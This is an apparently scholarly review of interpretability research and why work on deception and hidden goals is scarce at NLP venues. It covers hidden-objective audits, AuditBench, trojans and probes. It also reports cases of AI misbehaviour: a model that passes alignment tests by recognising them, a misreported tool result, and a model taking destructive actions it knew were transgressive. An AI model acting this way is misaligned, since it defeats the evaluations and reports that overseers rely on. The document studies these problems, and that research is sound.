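Researchers who find NLP reviewing too restrictive can submit elsewhere, and many now do. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) tracks 4,181 established NLP authors. On average, ACL venues accounted for roughly 80% of their papers until 2020 and 63% in 2025. The share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. The proportion of new authors whose first three NLP papers appeared mostly at machine learning venues rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024.

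A citation graph that starts from ACL and EMNLP misses more of the field each year. Mosbach and colleagues' graph stops at 2023 and does not start from machine learning conferences, safety forums or workshops such as BlackboxNLP. Work from those places could enter the graph if an ACL or EMNLP paper cited it, but it was not among the interpretability and analysis papers whose influence they compared with that of papers from other tracks.

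Citations give authors a reason to move from ACL to machine learning conferences. Jurgens compared each machine learning paper with the three most similar ACL papers from the same year and estimated that the machine learning papers received 75% more citations. When he compared papers by the same author, the difference was 118%. Authors may send their best work to machine learning conferences, and Jurgens does not claim that the venue caused the difference, but a student who saw the numbers might still conclude that it did.

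If NLP reviewers were keeping authors away from certain questions, authors who left should have changed what they studied. Jurgens found some sign of this. Authors who moved away from ACL venues had changed their detailed topics more than those who stayed, although their broad subfields were much the same. They may have moved because their interests had already changed, so it matters which change came first. Jurgens also does not analyze interpretability or safety separately.

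### Choosing methods and topics

In the most relevant later survey, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. When choosing the method, 52.9% had considered whether it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% whether it was popular and 29.4% whether rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model or assumed that they were. With so few respondents the percentages are rough, but they fit the idea that convenient tools shape research.

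Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a study with users. A similar check of ACL papers showed the same broad pattern, so the preference for new methods probably isn't caused by anything specific to NLP venues. The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

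Researchers can also follow a practice they distrust. The eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) doubted the rankings on language model leaderboards but still used them to narrow their options. Their doubts resemble the widespread unease about benchmarks in the 2022 survey, though eight interviews are too few to show how common the behaviour is.

Other surveys cover research goals and priorities. In *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025), only 16.2% of 303 researchers from NLP and related fields said that developing intelligent systems was a goal of their research. *Expert Survey* (2025) covers priorities in AI reliability and security, and gives monitoring AI agents and detecting capabilities that earlier tests missed as examples of promising areas. Comparing such a list with the topics of recent NLP papers would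 show where the two differ but would not explain the differences.

No survey appears to have asked NLP authors why they chose one interpretability question over another, or which projects they abandoned. Such a survey would not need to be unusually large. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) lists recent surveys of the NLP community with 135 to 327 respondents, enough to describe a range of views but not to represent the whole field. A new survey could ask interpretability authors what they would study if publication were guaranteed, and what they would study with unlimited computing power. If many chose deception or hidden behaviours only in answer to the first question, that would suggest that concerns about reviewers deter this work more than limited computing power does.

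## Interpretability published outside conferences

Interpretability researchers at AI companies can publish on their employer's website and depend less on conference acceptances. They can also study models that nobody outside the company can load. Their work gives some idea of which questions researchers choose when NLP reviewers have little influence.

Similarities between company and university research are easier to interpret than differences. If a company team studies a larger model than a university group does, the reason may be freedom from reviewers or more money. If both choose tiny models, NLP reviewers can't be the whole explanation, because the company team didn't need their approval.

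### From two-layer models to Claude

Anthropic began its work on language models with systems far smaller than GPT-2. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analysed small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These had at most two layers, containing only attention heads, while GPT-3, a leading model at the time, had 96 layers. The researchers were worried about harmful behaviour in large models, but found it "most fruitful to start with the simplest possible models".

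In a one-layer model of this kind, the score for each possible next word is a sum:

score = *D* + *H*₁ + *H*₂ + …

*D* depends only on the current word and captures pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Each *H* is the contribution of one attention head, which uses earlier words to raise or lower the scores of particular next words. A researcher can multiply out the weights and read the result as a table. One entry might show that "keep" earlier in a sentence makes "mind" more likely after "in".

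Induction heads appeared only once models had a second layer, which lets heads build on the output of earlier heads. The sum is less simple when a model also has MLP layers, as all ordinary transformers do. Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress on these layers, which process each position separately, and called this a major weakness of their work.

In the same month, Anthropic published a description of Garçon, its internal tool for studying large models, so lack of access does not explain the choice. The table shows the company's later choices, based on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a list of its interpretability publications.

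| Date | Model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Attention-only models with up to two layers | What algorithms do they learn? |
| September 2022 | Toy models | Why does one neuron respond to unrelated things? |
| October 2023 | One-layer transformer | Can an SAE separate the concepts? |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Does this work on a commercial model? |
| March 2025 | An 18-layer model, then Claude 3.5 Haiku | What steps lead from a prompt to an answer? |
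| July 2025 | Toy models | When do such methods misdescribe a computation? |

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that most neurons in early language models responded to a jumble of words and concepts, which held up progress until the team tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Seven months after the one-layer result, the researchers reported finding more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so these features could be about 3% of the total.

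Circuit tracing also began on a small model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on the 18-layer model before the team applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It produces an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

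Anthropic had its own large models and no reviewers to satisfy, yet it began with smaller models than most NLP authors use. It also returned to toy models after it had studied commercial ones. This is the strongest support so far for the explanation that researchers choose small systems because they make for good science. Anthropic also passed the test suggested in the opening section by eventually trying its methods on large models.

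Anthropic's questions were often no closer to safety than those at NLP conferences. They included how a model copies a repeated sequence, plans a rhyme and keeps count. The company found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed relevant to safety only two and a half years into the programme, so concern about dangerous AI evidently does not lead researchers directly to the study of deception.

### A search for a hidden objective

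In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise much closer to a safety question. According to Amodei, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong.

As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the organisers fine-tuned the model to have a hidden goal and did not tell the auditors what it was. The teams therefore had to work out for themselves what to suspect, rather than just look for evidence of a known goal. They used different techniques, which the organisers could then compare. The exercise was a proxy for finding a hidden goal that had arisen by accident in a future model.

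Some of the techniques required no access to the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues credit the exercise with introducing one in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. The exercise also used plain text completion, without the conversation format.

More than one blue team succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. This is good evidence that people can use these tools to find a planted fault, but weaker evidence that they need them, because a team's result also depends on its members' skill and there was only one model to investigate.

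AuditBench, the later test with 56 models, suggests that the target may have been fairly easy for interpretability methods. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed the exercise's idea of planting a behaviour by training a model on documents that describe it. Tools that use a model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained this way and given the gentler of two kinds of training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

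Writing the user's message worked better, but only when a second model supplied many varied prompts, which raised the investigating agent's success rate to 53.2%. Without those prompts, the agent did no better than with ordinary conversation.

A university group could repeat such an auditing exercise on an open-weight model, but it would have to recruit several teams of skilled auditors and might get only one result about one model.

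### Interpretability in system cards

By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability to investigate models before release and reporting the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They picked out features related to deception, distress and awareness of being tested, then monitored them on some of the conversations used in the later stages of training. A separate Claude-based system sorted through the flagged cases.

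The researchers also used activation oracles, which are copies of the model that they fine-tuned to describe activations in words. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The oracle's descriptions of activations from near the beginning of the message mentioned Russian before the message contained any direct clue to the user's native language, so the model seemed to have inferred it well before replying.

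In a more serious case, a software tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. The researchers suspected a deliberate lie because SAE features related to deception were active.

An attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, one mechanism drew on the tool's result and favoured 492, while another drew on the earlier calculation and favoured 491. The second had the stronger effect, so the model answered 491. Nothing in the graph indicated that the model intended to mislead.

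Just after the model wrote "491", features for deception and false information became active, and the oracle described the response as deceptive. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that deception had not caused the false report, but that the model recognised the report as misleading after writing it.

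The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. An oracle is itself a language model, so it can produce a plausible description that doesn't match the activations. Barez and colleagues recommend testing a model's explanations of its own processing by intervening on the parts of the model they mention. The same check would be useful here.

No one could have distinguished a lie from a competition between two answers using the conversation log alone, so the case is a good example of what examining the model's internals can add. A result like this is hard to turn into a conference paper because it concerns one incident in a private model and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

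In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It would now work on whatever seemed most likely to help with the arrival of AGI, using any method that worked. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already stopped hoping that interpretability would fully explain models by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him.

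The team gave two main reasons. Models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviours that researchers could study directly, and near-complete explanations were still "far out of reach" after years of work. The useful results had come from partial understanding.

In the team's favourite example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's usual alignment tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's researchers compared the activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction.

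The 8% may not be the true rate, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and could have had other effects. But the steering showed that the score of 0% was misleading. Anthropic repeated its automated audits with similar steering for Opus 4.6.

In the first half of 2024, the DeepMind team worked on making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately from few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error needed to be or what a better score would allow anyone to do. The researchers say they learned far more when they tried SAEs on practical tasks, including detecting harmful requests.

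This episode counts against the idea that conferences create benchmark culture. A well-funded company team with little need to impress NLP reviewers spent months improving a metric of doubtful value. The metric was easy to calculate and compare, which is also why a student might choose it. The team also admits to another familiar weakness, preferring "fancy" techniques to simple ones that work.

Under the new approach, a researcher starts with a goal that matters for future models, such as catching one that secretly works against its developers. She then picks a proxy task on which success would convince her that she had made progress toward that goal. She tries the simplest methods first, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. She develops a new method only if those fail.

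The team still explores ideas out of curiosity, but it aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and to drop it if not. That would be hard on a doctoral student learning the field, though probably no harder than spending a year on the wrong project.

In the post, the team is also sceptical of projects on GPT-2 small or toy models, because the results may be quirks that don't carry over to frontier models. It wants these projects to have an especially convincing link to a real goal. It applies the same standard to projects on models with planted behaviours, although it admires the hidden-objective exercise, which used such a model. Critics of NLP venues would recognise much of this argument, but the team directs it at the interpretability field in general, including its own past work.

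### Whether a measure can displace understanding

The DeepMind team acknowledges that a researcher who works hard enough on a proxy task may improve the measure without solving the problem behind it. Its example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a test full of such statements but miss a model that planned its lies less openly. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to change the proxy when it does.

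One commenter on the post objected to the whole approach, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. On this view, researchers who must show progress on a task every few weeks will abandon the questions that lead to real understanding. The commenter suggested that AI research had already made this mistake when it stopped trying to explain intelligence and began to pursue measurable performance.

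Other commenters replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI. The historical argument is also hard to test, since people remember Newton but not the curious researchers who found nothing.

Leo Gao raised a more specific objection, about safety, in 2025. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, a partial account of how a model works can't rule out a hidden failure in the part that nobody has explained. Gao therefore argues for ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account. He also wants measures, but of understanding, such as whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers would start with lenient versions and make them stricter as methods improved. Such work is expensive, and Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of a full explanation.

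The disagreement is therefore mostly about which measures to use. The DeepMind team says proxy tasks can test understanding, because a researcher can use an explanation to make a prediction and then check it. But if researchers continue only the projects that beat prompting on a practical task, an accurate explanation with no immediate use will look like a failure.

The DeepMind team's best example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, also follows the team's own rules rather loosely. Jack Lindsey led that work, and according to the post, his group tends to explore an interesting behaviour freely until it understands what is happening. He finds objective tasks useful for checking final results but not for guiding the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team thinks this approach works for Lindsey's group because the group is unusually good at exploration.

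### Two communities with different habits

NLP researchers had been studying the internals of language models for years before Anthropic did. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how a second community came to do similar work under another name.

Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 while studying image models at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish his work from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a model's answer. The distinction made sense in computer vision but was less helpful in NLP, where researchers were already studying neurons, attention heads and activations.

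Olah's approach moved to language models in 2021 and attracted people who worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Many came from outside NLP or even machine learning. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results at invitation-only workshops and on blogs, chat servers and sites such as the AI Alignment Forum. Some opposed formal publication because it might help others build more dangerous systems.

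Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The term can describe research that causally explains a model's behaviour, any study of model internals, research from the community that grew up around Olah's work, or all interpretability research. If a long-standing ACL author trains a probe to find out where a model stores grammatical number, her paper is mechanistic only in the second and fourth senses. The rising counts of papers on "mechanistic interpretability" in the previous section may therefore partly reflect a change in what researchers call their work.

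The separation caused friction. NLP researchers complained that newcomers ignored their papers and rediscovered old methods. The newcomers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. The two groups still had different standards after they began to mix. NLP researchers more often use linguistics or the theory of formal languages to decide what to look for, while the mechanistic community concentrates on circuits and quickly takes up Anthropic's latest work.

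This history suggests that safety-minded work is also scarce at NLP venues because much of it was never submitted there. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL venues, and the workshop held a panel with them in 2023. Mechanistic researchers still preferred machine learning conferences or new workshops of their own. ACL's restrictions on preprints had deterred some of them. This was an effect of the venue, but the restrictions applied to every topic, and ACL dropped them in 2024.

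Amodei sees more hostility, describing "substantial cultural resistance in academia" to mechanistic interpretability. He mentions reports that ICML rejected a popular workshop on weak grounds. He was not sure the reports were true, and ICML is a machine learning conference, so the incident is poor evidence about NLP reviewers.

Funding and student interest have also drawn NLP researchers towards the newer community. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism had given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that students were eager to work on it. Many NLP researchers adopted the label, so incentives outside conferences can also affect how academics describe their work, and possibly what they study.

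The boundary has since blurred. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, independent groups and universities, and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Saphra herself co-wrote the 2026 survey with Barez and colleagues.

### Money, mission and outside review

Besides being free from NLP reviewers, company researchers have far more computing power than the typical academic group and engineers to help them use it. They can also read the activations of private models and retrain them. This computing power, engineering help and model access could alone explain Anthropic's move from studying one-layer transformers to studying Claude.

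Independent groups help to separate the effect of reviewers from the effect of model access, because they can ignore reviewers but usually have no frontier model of their own. Redwood Research's choice of GPT-2 small suggests that access and the appeal of a simple system matter more than reviewers. But independent researchers often depend on grants, so funders' preferences may influence their work instead.

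Researchers also choose where to work. Anthropic's interpretability team says it wants to understand models to plan for safe AI, and DeepMind's team says its priority is to help AGI go well. Such teams presumably attract researchers who already care about safety, so if one of these teams studies hidden goals, the absence of reviewers may not have influenced that choice. Comparing the same people before and after they left a university would be more informative than comparing institutions.

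Companies also have commercial reasons for their choices. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to gain a "unique advantage" from interpretability, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. Anthropic decides which findings about its own products to publish. A system card that reports a model's awareness of wrongdoing is some evidence of candour, but readers can't know which analyses the company left out.

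Outside review of this work is limited. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research and found no instances of it doing so. Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, declined to give a formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have meant little without many more experiments. Their summaries in the system card cover the model's behaviour but not Anthropic's interpretation of its internals.

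Less review has some advantages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shares early experiments and minor findings that the team will probably never turn into papers, and asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. Other researchers can learn from a small result or a failed idea that would be difficult to publish at a conference. But they have to check the results themselves, and most of them have no way to check results on Claude's internals.

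## Researchers' arguments about the effect on alignment knowledge

Conferences keep no record of projects that students dropped before writing them up, but researchers can describe these projects in essays, interviews and forum comments. They can also explain their motives and argue about which answers matter most for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

This commentary can't show how common these problems are. Researchers who are happy with their field have little reason to write about its problems, and many of those who do write have a benchmark, a research programme or a job at stake. But researchers can use arguments to identify a particular kind of knowledge that might be missing, which an acceptance rate can't show.

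### Tasks that researchers pick for themselves

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper calls much of the field's progress "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Casper thinks researchers too often choose a model and a task that suit their methods, so their successes are weak evidence of how well the methods would work elsewhere.

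In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Casper said he wants interpretability to find dangerous behaviour that appears only on very unusual inputs. One example is a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because doing so serves some other goal. Testers who see only the inputs and outputs could easily miss both.

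Studying a task such as indirect object identification is poor preparation for finding out how a model might conceal a goal. Anyone can write down a procedure for finding the name that appears only once, so researchers know roughly what to look for inside the model. But people train neural networks mainly for problems they can't solve with a simple procedure, and nobody knows what procedure a model would use to conceal a goal. Researchers lack evidence that a method can find a mechanism nobody had guessed.

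Casper tried to get some of this evidence in February 2023 by setting two puzzles. For each, he trained a small network on data labelled by a secret rule and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. The first rule labelled images of handwritten digits 1 if they were very similar to or very different from one chosen image, and 0 otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn showed that the network had developed "detectors" and "anti-detectors" for the chosen image, and output 1 when either kind activated.

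The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. The rule for the classes was an arbitrary mixture of squares, square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the transformer computed its answers, but they argued that recovering the rule from it was impractical. The transformer seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs, not by any neat algorithm. Casper accepted this as a solution, "just with an asterisk".

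The first result is modest evidence that the methods can work on a task their users did not choose. The second is less encouraging for safety, because an auditor might explain a model's computation correctly and still miss the pattern it was trained on. Casper acknowledged that both networks were tiny. He had also published a hint for the first puzzle that let one person find the rule just by experimenting with the network.

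Casper planned a harder competition on trojans in an image classifier. Entrants would have to produce pictures that helped people recognise the triggers. With the best existing method, people chose the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time.

Casper was criticising AI safety researchers, so his complaint is not evidence that NLP reviewers cause the problem.

### Supervisors and ordinary motives

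Alignment researchers discussing academic interpretability online in 2022 suggested that reverse-engineering a model is hard to publish because it is difficult, doesn't fit the usual benchmarks and often produces a description instead of a score. On this view, a professor may not care about that, but students need papers, so a good supervisor should discourage them, within reason, from projects that would be much harder to publish.

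On this account, a supervisor's guess about how reviewers will respond can end a project before any reviewer sees it. Long, descriptive investigations of a single model are the most likely to be dropped. Studies of interpretability methods might suffer too, such as work on how a way of plotting a model's weights can mislead people.

The suggestion was tentative and concerned mechanistic work in general more than safety. Conferences have since published many more mechanistic papers, so a supervisor who gave this advice in 2022 might not give it now. A project on deception could still be harder to publish than one on grammar, but that would be a separate claim.

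In a debate over whether companies support interpretability for commercial gain, several other alignment researchers thought its practical attractions better explained its popularity. Newcomers can find well-defined projects that soon show whether an idea works. People trained in machine learning can contribute without first accepting unusual arguments about the future of AI, and they learn skills that are useful for well-paid jobs. Some of these researchers also thought the field was avoiding harder problems.

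These attractions would draw people to tractable questions at a company or on a grant as much as at a university. If they are the main cause, changing NLP reviewing would have little effect, and the most neglected problems would be those with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as deciding what should count as a hidden goal. Even Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, although it still needs people.

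### Old findings about old models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, criticises papers that make the best current systems seem less capable than they are, often by citing the failures of older ones.

His main example of delay is a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in the autumn of 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper's publication was nearly three years. In a similar check of EMNLP later that year, the gap was two years.

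Ten papers are a small sample, and some of the delay was the time needed for research and review. But unlike the 184-paper survey, this count specifically covers an NLP analysis track. Bowman also notes that researchers often have an incentive to choose an older model, because they can first check that they can reproduce effects others have reported. Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is attractive for much the same reason, and this incentive can exist even if reviewers don't prefer old models.

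The papers might have been easy to update, because newer models such as DeBERTa were so similar to BERT that researchers could usually have applied the same analysis unchanged. Using newer models could have led to very different conclusions. On one small common-sense test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa got 96% right.

Later authors can make the problem worse by not saying which model failed. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage made reading-comprehension systems answer questions wrongly. The best system they tested scored 81 out of 100 with the original passages and 39 with the hardest set of altered ones. XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 89 and 69. Bowman found papers from 2020 that still cited the original result as evidence about current systems.

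Alignment researchers do not know whether reported weaknesses persist in capable models. Suppose a safety team reads that language models cannot keep track of what another person believes. The team might conclude that the models cannot yet deceive anyone over several steps, and put off testing for such deception. If the finding came from BERT, it would be almost no evidence about a frontier model. An old negative result can also make a safety method look useless. The failure of Boxo and colleagues' deception probes in their smallest model could have had this effect.

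Bowman also summarises the arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He writes that if those concerns are valid, NLP should prioritise interpretability, control and evaluation over building bigger models. ACL published the paper in 2022, so a paper making this argument could pass NLP peer review, at least when an established researcher wrote it.

### The defence of toy problems

A reader of Casper's post objected that he had gone too far in saying future challenges should not be toy problems. The reader argued that toy problems are open to more people, cost less to retry and isolate one difficulty at a time. A new method may perform badly at first and improve later, but few people would spend much money on it before it improves. Researchers can always discard solutions that do not scale.

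If the two students' first idea about the six heads in their one-billion-parameter model is wrong, they may find out the same afternoon and try another. They can also test every head in the model. With a model a hundred times as large, they might wait days for each attempt and test far fewer ideas.

Some toy projects also serve as training. Students in other sciences spend years on problems that no established researcher would study, and newcomers to interpretability have used published lists of small projects in the same way. Counts of small-model papers may therefore partly reflect how many people are learning the subject. A fast-growing field would have many such papers even if its experienced researchers had stopped writing them.

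Casper replied that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and a lack of scalability had helped make the field relatively unproductive. He does not object to exploratory work, but he thinks it takes up too much of the field's effort.

The reader's argument depends on somebody discarding the solutions that fail, which requires testing them on larger models. The experiments on transfer show that such tests are possible, but few researchers have run them at 70 billion parameters. The defence is persuasive for a first paper on a new method, but much weaker for the tenth paper on the same small model, when people would probably learn more from a replication on a capable model.

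### Whether safety is the right measure

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, questions how closely the field should tie itself to safety. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he writes that he is optimistic about interpretability's long-term contribution to safety but has no success story yet. He attributes most of the safety gains so far to testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well.

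Potts gives the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). As far as the public knows, no one used a circuit or an activation at any stage. Potts calls flattery "safety-adjacent" and says that a meaningful role for interpretability here would have convinced him.

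Others are more pessimistic. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 forum post, argues that other methods could probably do better at anything people hope to do with interpretability, especially countering deception. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that attempts at practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods, though it describes the field as exciting again.

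The most useful evidence would be tests against deception that compare interpretability with the best method that doesn't use it. AuditBench is one such test, and its results mostly favour the pessimists. The best counterevidence came shortly after Potts's essay, when Anthropic used steering to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean test results were misleading. Potts could reasonably count this as a success, though it is only one case.

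Potts's advice was to strengthen the theory, analyse phenomena that "people genuinely care about", achieve more concrete improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety". He offered this as a way to meet less scepticism and recruit more talented colleagues. However, he writes that if he were responsible for judging a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing at first but also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because behavioural tests will eventually stop being enough.

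He also thinks critics overlook how interpretability has already improved model design. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Some alignment researchers would see this as a drawback because they fear that interpretability will make AI more powerful before anyone can make it safe. Others doubt that interpretability has improved capabilities much so far.

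Potts's advice to study problems that matter to people would take researchers away from toy tasks, and some of them might choose to study deception. But many other problems matter to people, and models' mistakes in medicine or translation are easier to observe and label than their hidden goals. If the field followed all four of Potts's recommendations, it could become more useful and still learn little about deception.

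*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post about the turn to pragmatic interpretability, argues that researchers should be honest about whether they want to understand a model or improve a metric. Its example is activation oracles, whose answers may be useful without explaining the mechanism. A safety team that relied on an oracle could catch some deceptive answers without knowing how the model produced them, and so would have little idea when the oracle might fail.

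### Proposed changes to venues and funding

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, so people who build medical AI or autonomous vehicles can't certify that a finding is valid and don't use it. Lan and colleagues cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions, and call for guidelines developed through "continuous collaborative reviewing". Conference reviewing is badly suited to resolving such conflicts because it ends with the decision on one paper, and the contradictory result may not appear until the following year.

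Software could do some of the checking. Tan's *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* presents MechEvalAgent, a system for evaluating interpretability research done by AI. It checks whether the work followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether the findings generalise. The last check is the most relevant to alignment, because repeating an experiment on GPT-2 small only confirms a fact about that model. Easier checking would also help with replications and negative results, which BlackboxNLP's organisers said often had no suitable venue.

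Bowman proposed a rule that papers reporting a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He limited the rule to failures because researchers usually try to repeat a success on the next generation of models but seldom retest a failure. ARR's guidelines now cover part of Bowman's rule by asking authors to justify their choice of models.

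The rule would require authors to add only a few sentences and would make old results less misleading, but it wouldn't produce new results on capable models. To get those results, Bowman recommended tools that let researchers run an existing analysis on a new model with little extra work. Repeating his ten-paper count for each year's interpretability track would be an easy way to check whether the gap shrank after ARR introduced its guidance on model choice in October 2024.

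A new track can help a neglected subject, though the evidence is ambiguous. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers who studied models' internals struggled to find an audience before the BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018. It quickly became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. ACL added an interpretability track in 2020, and the number of papers then grew rapidly. But the subject was already popular when ACL created the track, so the track may have been as much a result of the growth as a cause. A permanent safety track could similarly attract submissions, and would at least make their acceptance rate visible.

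Competitions have produced modest results. Casper offered small prizes for two puzzles, and one team solved both within a few months, while several other people tried and got stuck. The winners asked for the money to go to charity, which suggests that money was not their main motive. Four teams entered the shared task that Arad and colleagues ran at BlackboxNLP, whose rewards included a published comparison of methods. Both contests produced work on their organisers' questions, but neither was about deception.

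Grants can pay for work that is hard to publish, such as planting hidden behaviours in a large model or repeating someone else's experiment at scale. Nobody appears to have compared the questions grant holders study with those of similar researchers who did not get a grant, so the effect of grants on the choice of questions is unknown. The support may also not last, because some members of the alignment community already question the value of mechanistic interpretability, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out. If the community lost interest in the field, some of the money and many of the researchers could leave. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect others to continue out of curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use, but those researchers may have less reason to choose the questions that matter most for safety.
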